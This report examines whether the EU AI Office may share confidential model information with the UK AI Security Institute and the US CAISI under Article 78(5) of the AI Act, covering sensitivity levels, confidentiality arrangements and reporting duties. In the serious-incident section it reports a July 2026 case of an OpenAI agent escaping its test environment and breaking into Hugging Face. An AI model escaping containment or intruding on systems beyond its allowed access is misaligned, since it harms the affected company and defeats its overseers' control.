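# Information sharing between the EU AI Office and AI authorities outside the EU, and what it would take to extend it to the UK and the US

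## Which bodies would share information, and what kinds of information are at stake?

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in countries outside the EU, provided the two sides have first agreed how to protect it. The European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises the most capable AI models. Its obvious counterparts are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), government bodies that test such models, often before release. Neither is a regulator in the ordinary sense, because companies give them access to models by agreement and neither body can fine a company or keep a model off the market.

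Authorities want to share information because they are all looking at the same products. A handful of companies, most of them American, build the leading models, and banks, hospitals and ministries on both sides of the Atlantic use them. The EU, UK and US governments had very unequal knowledge of one such model, Claude Mythos, which the American company Anthropic announced in spring 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts it among the models that marked a jump in AI's ability to carry out large cyberattacks unaided. Weeks after its release, the US agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models, and that Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity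 agency. UK AISI had tested the model, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that Anthropic's documentation lists several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI.

### The European AI Office

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the AI Office within the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission's digital policy department, and gave it a part in the Commission's cooperation with countries outside the EU. The office's powers come from the AI Act, which followed later that year. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the act defines "AI Office" as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. The office therefore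 has no legal personality of its own, and a foreign authority that deals with it is legally dealing with the Commission.

The AI Office is the only one of the three bodies that can compel companies to act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office is responsible for general-purpose models, AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Member states' authorities oversee most other AI systems.

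The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reported by Pisonero Hernández. Many of the others promote AI rather than regulate it; the office also has units for robotics, health and "societal good". Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* says the two units that deal with compliance and the risks of advanced models have 71 people between them, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts to these units during 2027.

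### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, without an act of Parliament. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) reports that it was renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025 to signal a focus on national security and crime. The institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has close ties to the security services and Downing Street. Its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. One of its stated tasks is to inform allied governments about emerging risks, so its mission already includes some kind of information sharing.

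The UK AI Security Institute cannot force a company to show it anything. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that only legislation would change this, and that until then the institute depends on the goodwill of developers. It also depends to some degree on Washington. In September 2026, according to a Politico report cited in the paper, the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had completed their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. The institute still has some influence, since Transformer describes its work as feeding into regulatory regimes and the work of the National Cyber Security Centre, but it is not a regulator.

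### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI also began in 2023 as an AI safety institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, renamed it and gave it a mandate focused on national security and foreign competitors. The Department of Commerce presented the change as a break with regulation. By October 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which follows President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI". Even the center's official page still uses "CAISI" in the titles of its publications.

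CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. NIST's authority comes from statute, but Transformer notes that no law sets out CAISI's own responsibilities and that neither federal agencies nor AI companies are legally required to heed its findings. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to write CAISI into law. According to Transformer, the bill would mostly let CAISI continue its current work with more stability and a little more money, so passing it would not by itself make CAISI a regulator.

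CAISI has by far the smallest budget of the three. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's. The figures agree if CAISI's budget includes a two-year loan from a government technology fund, which brings it to about $15 million, according to IFP. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. For 2027, the administration has asked Congress for $27 million and 34 new posts for AI work, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

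It is less clear who directs the center than which agency houses it. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of plans to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A foreign authority seeking an agreement with the center might reasonably ask whether NIST, the Commerce Department or the White House would have to approve it.

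NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among the center's tasks. American officials could well count the AI Act as such regulation, in which case the center would be sharing information with the enforcer of a law that it has instructions to resist.

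### Regulators in the UK and the US

Neither the UK nor the US has a single national regulator for AI. In the UK, existing regulators apply existing law. The data protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office, covers personal data, Ofcom covers online platforms, the Financial Conduct Authority covers financial firms, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers medical software. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission acts against deceptive products, the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain AI, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for vehicles. Some states, including California, have also passed their own laws for developers of advanced models.

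These bodies have legal powers but mostly see AI in use within their own sector, while the two institutes see the models themselves but have no legal powers. The US government did use compulsion against a leading developer in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested the models days earlier, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The intelligence services have also gained a larger role. In October the White House put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a task force with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

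### Basic terms

The AI Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The definition excludes models that a company is using for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. UK AISI and CAISI see many models at or near that stage.

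*Systemic risk* is a risk specific to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. The capability threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. The European Commission's examples include cyberattacks, manipulation of people, models that escape human control, damage to fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. CAISI's narrower list covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. UK AISI covers those areas but also studies manipulation and whether people can keep control of AI systems, so its coverage is closer to the Commission's.

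*Pre-deployment testing* means testing by a government body before a company releases its model. The AI Act does not define the term, which comes from the two institutes' practice. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

A *serious incident* is a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents. The definition requires that harm has already occurred, which makes some cases hard to classify. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent,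 a model acting on its own over many steps, escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that members of Congress cited the case as a reason to act. Whether a break-in like this meets the EU definition would depend on what it damaged. An escape that engineers stop in time would probably not meet it, even though other authorities might want to know about it.

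### A scale of sensitivity

The information at stake ranges from free software to state secrets, and an agreement that suits one end of that range will not work at the other. The table lists seven kinds, from least to most sensitive.

| Level | Kind of information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published methods | Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri say evaluators in several countries use |
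| 2 | Unpublished test methods | A secret set of questions that measures how far a model would help someone make a biological weapon |
| 3 | Test results on a named model | The vulnerabilities that UK AISI found in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, before OpenAI disclosed them |
| 4 | Incident reports | A developer's detailed account to an authority of a case like the Hugging Face break-in |
| 5 | Company safety documents | A developer's full, unredacted report on a model's risks and on the safeguards against them |
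| 6 | Access to the model itself | A version with its safeguards reduced or removed, such as developers frequently give CAISI |
| 7 | Classified findings | Results of the US government's secret tests of models' cyber capabilities |

At levels 1 and 2, the authority that wrote the material normally owns it and can decide whether to share it. Level 2 material is kept secret because developers could train a model on leaked test questions, which would undermine the test, and because some questions may themselves teach readers about weapons.

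From level 3 upwards, disclosure can harm a company. Attackers can use an unfixed vulnerability, and competitors can use a poor result on an unreleased model. Incident reports can also expose a company to investigation or to claims from victims, and they often contain the attacked organisation's secrets. Safety documents are more sensitive still, because they may explain how the safeguards work and therefore how to defeat them. Access to the model differs from a document because anyone who has it can run tests that produce new findings. If someone steals a copy of the model, the developer cannot recover it.

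Level 7 covers state secrets. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the US Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. In *CAISI Letter*, an appeal to the White House, Republican senator Budd (2026) notes that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share these assessments even with AI developers and researchers. A foreign regulator would have lower priority for access than either group.

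Governments can also change how tightly they restrict the same kind of information. On 1 May 2026 CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. By 9 June the press was reporting that the White House had restricted the center, and Budd wrote to ask that it keep publishing its research. Publication may not have stopped completely, because NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which was released only in mid-June. Even so, a partner that relied on CAISI's published results would have seen fewer of them within weeks, although their technical content had not changed.

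The most direct study of sharing between the AI Office and UK AISI deals mainly with the lower levels. *Looking ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the two bodies develop standards jointly, agree on consistent measures for evaluations, meet periodically to interpret results and keep a channel open for incidents. It advises them to work separately where confidentiality or sensitivity requires it. It also stresses that UK AISI handles companies' proprietary information, while the AI Office is a regulator. A developer that voluntarily shows UK AISI an unreleased model may hesitate if the findings could reach an authority that can fine it. This concern has been somewhat weaker since August 2026, because the AI Office can now demand documents and access directly, even if a developer refuses to work with UK AISI.

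## What does the EU AI Act allow the AI Office to share with authorities outside the EU?

Article 78(5) of the AI Act sets two main conditions for sharing confidential information outside the EU. The recipient must be a "regulatory authority", and a confidentiality arrangement must already be in place. The article also contains some vaguer tests. The two conditions apply only to confidential information, so what the AI Office can share without meeting them depends largely on what counts as confidential.

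### The general duty of confidentiality

Article 78, reproduced in full on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* page, sets out the act's confidentiality rules. Paragraph 1 binds the Commission, the national authorities that supervise products on the market, the bodies that certify products, and anyone else involved in applying the act. An outside expert hired by the AI Office to test a model would therefore have the same duty of confidentiality as the office's own staff. Articles 53 and 55, which set out the duties of general-purpose model providers, extend this protection to the documents those companies hand over.

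The confidentiality duty covers intellectual property and trade secrets, including source code. It also protects inspections and investigations, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. A company can give up the protection of its own secrets by agreeing to let the AI Office pass on its documents (a company waiver), but it cannot consent on behalf of an investigator or a security service.

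The act's preamble gives little guidance on sharing information with authorities outside the EU. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page presents confidentiality as a basis for trust between EU and national authorities, and does not mention third countries.

Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers. They must protect the data against cyberattacks and delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Office therefore could not demand a document from a developer solely to share it with a foreign partner. It could share only what it had collected for its own work and had not yet deleted. The partner could keep its copy after the AI Office deleted the original, unless it had promised to delete the copy too.

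Paragraph 3 covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission. Some of this information concerns certain high-risk AI systems that police, border, immigration and asylum authorities use. If disclosing it would endanger public and national security, the holder must first consult the national authority that supplied it and the agency that uses the system. The wording could also mean that the holder must consult the supplying authority in every case. The exchanges may not include sensitive operational data, such as details that could undermine a prosecution. If a police force has developed such a system itself, the technical documentation must remain on its premises, and only supervisory staff with security clearance may see it.

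These rules will rarely affect the AI Office's dealings with foreign testing institutes, because the office gets most of its information on general-purpose models from the companies. They could matter if a French authority sent the office a file on a police system built on such a model. The office would have to consult the French authority before sharing the file, but would not strictly need its consent. The stricter Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of digital products, requires the prior agreement of the authority that supplied the information (Springflod, *Article 63 Confidentiality*).

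Paragraph 4 preserves the rights and duties that authorities already have to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". The member states' governments added the words about cross-border cooperation, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which compares the negotiating texts side by side. It is unclear whether they meant only borders within the EU. Even if they also meant borders with other countries, the paragraph creates no new right to share. It stops the confidentiality rules from blocking rights and duties in other laws, such as a product safety law that requires the Commission to warn others of a danger. If paragraph 4 gave the AI Office a general right to send confidential information abroad, paragraph 5 would be unnecessary.

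### Necessity and trade agreements

Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with authorities in countries outside the EU but does not require it, so a foreign authority has no right to receive anything. The paragraph includes no procedure for requests, no deadline and no appeal against a refusal. The word "exchange" suggests that information will go both ways, but it is unclear whether the AI Office may send a document without receiving something in return.

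The act requires an exchange to be necessary but does not specify for what. If it must be necessary for the AI Office's own enforcement, the office could send a document abroad to get help with testing a model, but not to help a foreign government with a problem of its own. If it can also be necessary for the foreign authority's work, the office could do both. The wider reading fits the word "exchange" better, since each side in an exchange normally provides something the other needs.

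The European Parliament wanted to allow exchanges only where "strictly necessary", but the negotiators settled on "necessary". Paragraph 2 uses "strictly necessary" for requests to companies, so the wording makes it slightly easier for the AI Office to send a document abroad than to obtain it. The practical difference is probably small, because the general EU principle of proportionality would still oblige the office to send no more than the purpose required.

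An exchange must also be in accordance with relevant provisions of international and trade agreements. This most naturally means that it must not breach any agreement that applies, though it could also mean that the EU needs an agreement providing for such exchanges with the country concerned. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, for example, requires members to give companies legal protection for trade secrets. A careful exchange between two authorities would probably not conflict with that requirement, but it might if the recipient passed a developer's secrets to a domestic competitor.

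### What is a "regulatory authority"?

The AI Act defines market surveillance authorities, notifying authorities and national competent authorities, all of which are within the EU. It does not define a "regulatory authority" of a third country. This is the most important gap in paragraph 5, because the foreign bodies that know most about advanced models are testing institutes, which may not count as regulatory authorities.

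In ordinary usage, a regulatory authority is a body with legal power over companies, such as the power to make binding rules, grant licences, carry out inspections or impose penalties. The structure of the article supports this narrow reading, because paragraph 5 is an exception to a duty of confidentiality and EU courts tend to interpret exceptions narrowly. Elsewhere, the act uses different terms for bodies in third countries, with "public authorities" in Article 2 and "competent authorities" in Article 66. The legislators could have used "public authorities" in paragraph 5 if they had wanted to include every government body with an interest in AI.

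A wider reading would include public bodies whose technical work regulation depends on. The European Medicines Agency, for instance, evaluates new medicines but the Commission formally authorises them, and few people would deny that the agency is a regulatory authority. The purpose of paragraph 5 also gives this reading some support. The paragraph protects secrets by requiring a confidentiality arrangement with adequate guarantees, and a testing institute can keep secrets as well as a regulator can. However, the comparison with the medicines agency is imperfect, because companies must go through its evaluation to sell many medicines across the EU, whereas they can usually decline to work with a voluntary testing institute.

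UK AISI and CAISI would therefore pass only on the wider reading or by acting through a body with enforcement powers.

The drafting history does not settle the matter. The Commission's 2021 draft already used the words "regulatory authorities" in what was then Article 70(4), and the Council of the European Union document shows that neither Parliament nor the member states proposed changing them. The table compares the successive versions with the equivalent sentence in the Cyber Resilience Act.

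| Text | When exchange is allowed | Trade agreements mentioned? | What can be shared | With whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission draft, 2021 | "where necessary" | No | Confidential information | Regulatory authorities |
| Member states' position, 2022 | "where necessary" | No | Confidential information | Regulatory authorities |
| Parliament's position, 2023 | "where strictly necessary" | Yes | Confidential information | Regulatory authorities |
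| AI Act, 2024 | "where necessary" | Yes | Confidential information | Regulatory authorities |
| Cyber Resilience Act, 2024 | "where necessary" | No | Sensitive information | Relevant authorities |

Parliament's reference to trade agreements survived, but it has no bearing on who counts as a regulator. Negotiators had provisionally agreed the wording by 25 September 2023, the date of the document. The UK and the US set up their institutes only in the following months, so the drafters cannot have meant either to include or to exclude them. The 2021 draft was mainly about high-risk AI systems, which it treated much like other regulated products, so the natural foreign counterparts were product regulators. EU law on medical devices had used an almost identical sentence, also with "regulatory authorities", since 2017.

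The Cyber Resilience Act offers a better argument for the narrow reading. The same institutions adopted it four months after the AI Act, and the two sentences are nearly identical. But the Cyber Resilience Act uses the term "relevant authorities", which plainly includes bodies without regulatory powers, such as the national agencies that handle cyberattacks. A developer's lawyer could argue that the legislators knew how to write a wide provision and chose not to write one in the AI Act.

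This argument deserves only limited weight, because different teams negotiated the two laws and varied other words with no obvious change in meaning. For example, one law uses "confidential information" and "an adequate level of confidentiality" where the other uses "sensitive information" and "an adequate level of protection". The ordinary meaning of "regulatory" is a stronger reason to doubt that a testing institute qualifies. If the question reached the Court of Justice, the comparison might support a narrow ruling but would be unlikely to decide the case alone.

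### What must a confidentiality arrangement contain?

The arrangement, which may be bilateral or multilateral, must exist before the exchange, so the AI Office cannot send a document in an emergency and agree the terms afterwards. The act does not make clear who the other party must be, because it refers to regulatory authorities of third countries "with which" the EU side has concluded arrangements. If "which" refers to the authorities, each foreign body needs its own arrangement, but if it refers to the countries, one arrangement with a government could cover several of its regulators. It is safest for the arrangement to name every body that will receive information.

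It is also unclear whether an arrangement that the Commission signs would let national authorities in the EU share information too. This matters less for general-purpose models, because the Commission supervises them itself.

The arrangement must guarantee an adequate level of confidentiality, but Article 78 doesn't define "adequate" or set a procedure for assessing it. In data protection law, the Court of Justice has interpreted "adequate" protection abroad as protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. That ruling concerned a fundamental right to privacy, and the Court might be less demanding about trade secrets. The Commission would in any case need to know which secrecy laws bind the recipient's staff, whether people could obtain the documents under freedom of information law, and how securely the recipient would store them. It would probably also want the recipient to use the information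 only for the purpose for which the office sent it (a use restriction) and to pass it on only with the office's consent (originator control).

In other fields, the Commission does not always insist on a treaty. For example, the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, has made a confidentiality commitment covering information from DG GROWTH, the Commission's industry department, which may include trade secrets. In it, the FDA "understands" that DG GROWTH shares such information in confidence and considers protecting it critical.

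This cautious language is typical of non-binding documents. The European Union's *Reply to the questionnaire on the practice of States and international organisations* (2024) advises drafters to avoid or minimise words such as "shall", "agree", "undertake" and "commit" in texts that are not meant to be binding. A document without any of these words probably could not guarantee anything by itself, so the guarantee would have to come mainly from the recipient's own law, for example a statute that punishes officials who disclose trade secrets. A non-binding arrangement could then record how that law applies to information from the EU. If a country had no such law, the Commission would have more reason to seek a binding agreement.

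### Who can conclude an arrangement for the EU?

Article 78(5) assumes that the Commission can conclude confidentiality arrangements but does not set out the procedure, which comes from the EU treaties. The Commission or DG CONNECT would sign an arrangement, since the AI Office has no legal personality. The European Union reply describes three kinds of document.

| Document | Legally binding? | Who approves it | Role of the European Parliament |
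|---|---|---|---|
| International agreement under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) | Yes | The Council, which represents the member states, authorises negotiations, signature and conclusion | Consent or consultation |
| Non-binding instrument, such as a memorandum of understanding | No | The Council endorses it and the Commission decides to sign | None |
| Administrative arrangement | No | The Commission or one of its departments, within its administrative powers | None |

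A "memorandum of understanding" that contains legal obligations is an international agreement despite its title, so the Commission would need to follow the procedure in Article 218.

Cooperation arrangements between the Commission and foreign authorities can lead to disputes over whether they are binding. Around the turn of the century, Commission officials and their American counterparts agreed guidelines on regulatory cooperation. According to Advocate General Alber's opinion of 25 September 2003, France asked the Court of Justice to annul them, arguing that they amounted to a binding agreement that only the Council could conclude. The Court dismissed the case in 2004 because the two sides had not intended to bind themselves.

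The Court of Justice was less favourable to the Commission in a later dispute, *Council v Commission* (2016). The case concerned a non-binding document on a Swiss contribution of 45 million francs to Croatia, which had just joined the EU. The Council had asked the Commission to hold discussions with Switzerland. When these succeeded, the Commission signed the document on the EU's behalf without going back to the Council. It argued that it was only carrying out a policy the Council had already set.

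The Court annulled the Commission's decision to sign because signing such a document requires assessing the EU's interests, which is policymaking and belongs to the Council. It was not enough that the final text matched the Council's original mandate, since nobody could know its content when the talks began. The Court kept the decision's effects in place until a new decision could replace it, to avoid damaging relations with Switzerland. The UK, then a member state, had intervened on the Council's side.

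The Council's legal service interpreted the ruling very broadly in the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016). It concluded that the Council must authorise both the opening of negotiations and the signature for every non-binding document whose content involves the EU, even if a single Commission department signs it. On that view, DG CONNECT could not avoid the need for Council authorisation just by signing a confidentiality arrangement in its own name.

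The legal service's note goes further than the judgment, and the service was defending its own institution's powers. The note describes a decision to sign a non-binding document as "always and in itself" policymaking. The Court referred more narrowly to agreements "such as the agreement at issue", and noted that the amount and duration of the Swiss payment were essential policy choices. A short text on how officials handle each other's documents involves no comparable choice. The European Union reply, written eight years after the judgment, still treats administrative arrangements as a separate category that doesn't need Council endorsement. One of its examples is an arrangement with the Swiss medicines regulator on exchanging non-public information.

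An arrangement on AI would fall between the Swiss payment and routine administration. The legislators already allowed exchanges in Article 78(5), so the Commission could argue that it is only implementing the act. But choosing to share secrets about American companies' models with a particular government would be politically sensitive, especially if that government passed them to its intelligence services. The Council of the European Union's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017) describes procedures under which the Commission is supposed to send the Council the texts of non-binding instruments in good time. It would be prudent to use an administrative arrangement for a narrow text on confidentiality, and to seek the Council's endorsement if the text also sets out joint policy or commits the EU to regular cooperation.

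The European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the act, cannot fill this role. Article 66, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, lists among the board's tasks contributing to effective cooperation with the competent authorities of non-EU countries and with international organisations. The board could discuss which countries to approach, or gather national authorities' views on a draft arrangement. Its task does not include signing arrangements or releasing company secrets, and a foreign body does not become a regulatory authority under Article 78(5) by cooperating with the board.

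### Professional secrecy, public access and personal data

Other EU laws would still apply after the Commission signed an arrangement. Article 339 TFEU forbids EU officials, even after they leave their jobs, to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about companies. EU courts generally treat information as covered if only a limited number of people know it, its disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interests that could be harmed deserve protection. Unpublished details of a model's safeguards would normally qualify. Article 78(5) of the AI Act gives officials a legal basis for a controlled exchange, but an official who sent the same details informally to a counterpart abroad could breach both the treaty and the act.

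Public access is a bigger worry for the foreign partner. Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to request documents the Commission holds, including those it has received from others. If UK AISI sent the AI Office an unpublished test report, a journalist could ask for it. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm public security or international relations. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies release. It normally consults the outside author but makes the decision itself, so it cannot promise a foreign institute a veto over the release of ordinary documents. It does need the originator's consent to release material classified as confidential or higher. The European Union reply confirms that the regulation also applies to non-binding instruments and administrative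 arrangements, so the partners should expect outsiders to ask for the text of their arrangement.

Personal data is easier to manage. Safety reports may name employees, and incident reports may contain users' conversations with a model or details of victims. Under Regulation 2018/1725, the data protection law for EU institutions, the AI Office can transfer such data to a country that the Commission has found to protect it adequately. Otherwise it generally needs safeguards in a binding instrument, or in an administrative arrangement that the European Data Protection Supervisor has authorised. The regulation makes exceptions for particular situations, including important reasons of public interest. The office could often remove the names, since a foreign institute studying a model's ability to write malicious software seldom needs to know who reported the problem.

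### An example: a safety report and a general warning

Suppose a government testing institute outside the EU asks the AI Office for a developer's safety report on a model. The institute has its own laboratory and a good reputation, but no enforcement powers. It has found that the model can help attackers break into industrial control systems, and wants to know whether the developer found the same thing.

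The AI Office would first check whether it has the report. Providers of general-purpose models submit their documents through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission. If the report is not among them, the office can request it only for its own supervisory work. If the office already has the report, the report is almost certainly confidential.

The request could pass the necessity test, at least in part. The institute has a specific safety question, and the answer may help the AI Office too. But the question concerns one kind of cyberattack, so the office would struggle to justify sharing chapters on biological weapons or the developer's internal organisation. It would also ask why the institute could not get the relevant pages from the developer. Trade agreements would probably not be an obstacle, although the office's lawyers would need to check any that apply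 to the country.

The institute must also count as a "regulatory authority". On the narrow reading, it does not, regardless of its technical ability. The office might be able to send the report to a regulator in the same country, but that would help the institute only if the arrangement allowed the regulator to pass the report on to it. On the wider reading, the institute could qualify if a regulator formally used its findings to make decisions.

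Even then, the AI Office could not share the document without a confidentiality arrangement. It would have to consider whether any existing arrangement covered the institute and this type of document, and whether it adequately protected against leaks, freedom of information requests and use for other purposes. If the request met all of these conditions, the AI Office could still refuse, for example because it was investigating the developer and did not want to reveal its evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page describes separate rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on access to the file and the protection of confidential information in cases that may end in a fine.

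The exchange would be much easier if the developer consented. The AI Office would then no longer need to protect the developer's trade secrets from the institute, so there would be a good argument that paragraph 5 does not apply to those secrets. The office would still have to protect any investigation, security interest or third party's secrets. In many cases the simplest solution would be for the developer to send the report directly to the institute, which Article 78 does not prevent.

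Now suppose the AI Office wants to send the same institute a general warning that several recent models from different developers can find weaknesses in industrial control systems more reliably than published tests suggest. It also wants to advise evaluators to add longer tasks to their tests. The message doesn't include the name of any company or model, instructions that an attacker could use, or classified or personal information.

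This message contains nothing confidential, so paragraph 5 does not apply. The institute does not have to be a regulatory authority to receive it, and the office does not need an arrangement, a waiver or the Council's approval to send it. Professional secrecy is not an obstacle either, so the office could email the warning immediately or publish it.

The office would need to check that the warning did not reveal more than it stated. If only one developer had a model with the described ability, specialists could identify the model even if the warning did not name it, and might learn of an unpublished test result. A warning could also alert a company to an investigation or point attackers to an unfixed weakness. A more specific warning, naming the model and describing the weakness, would raise most of the same difficulties as sharing the safety report. The Commission might then rely on paragraph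 4, but only if another law gave it a right or duty to send such a warning abroad.

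## What does the AI Office know that the UK and US do not, and what do they know that it does not?

The AI Office learns about advanced models mainly from documents companies must give it, while UK AISI and CAISI learn mainly by testing the models. The office therefore tends to know more about how a company manages its risks and, since autumn 2026, about what went wrong inside two American laboratories. UK AISI and CAISI know more about what a model can do before its release, especially with its safeguards removed.

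### What companies must tell the AI Office

A developer's first duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that the model will meet it. The AI Act presumes that a model meets this threshold if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies plan training on this scale in advance, so the office can hear of a model well before its release, although it learns little from the notification about what the model can do.

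Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation on each general-purpose model, covering its design and size, its training data, and the computing power and energy used to train it. For models with systemic risk, the documentation also covers test results and attempts to make the model misbehave. Developers have to send the documentation to the AI Office only if the office asks for it.

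The office gets more revealing documents under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as one way for companies to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories with the most capable models write a *safety and security framework* explaining how they assess and limit risks across all their models. They give the office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. They also write a *model report* on each model, with the risks they found and their reasons for considering the release acceptable, and normally send it to the office by the day of release.

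The model report can contain some of what other governments know. Signatories must include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as their confidentiality duties allow, so a developer could pass on a UK AISI test report if the institute agreed. But the code lets companies redact whatever national security law requires them to. If the US government classified its findings on a model, the developer could not include them.

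Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" under Article 55. The code sets deadlines for these reports, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
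| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then update the office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. These reports don't cover incidents the company never notices.

Neither the UK nor the US has a national equivalent of this duty. California has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, usually within 15 days, but the reports go to the state's emergency services office, not to CAISI.

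### Articles 91 to 93

The AI Office can also obtain information that companies do not send. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, that article lets the Commission ask a developer for its documentation or any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the office, can prompt a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

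Article 92 allows the office to test a model after consulting the board of member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for testing: the company's answers were insufficient to judge whether it complies, or the office is investigating a systemic risk. The office can demand access through an API, the interface other software uses to communicate with the model, or through further technical means, including source code. It can also appoint outside experts to run the tests. The article does not mention versions with reduced safeguards. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to include them, but a company could contest that.

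According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a company comply with its basic duties under Articles 53 and 54, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also request steps to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on basic duties does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for the most capable models. If a developer assessed such a model's risks badly, the Commission would therefore probably have to evaluate the model before requesting better safeguards, unless it instead asked the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

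A company that ignores one of these requests can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change Articles 91 to 93. The Commission's edition of the act marks every amended passage, and it marks none in these three articles. The law firm Cooley notes that the enforcement powers kept their start date of 2 August 2026, although the amendments delayed other parts of the act.

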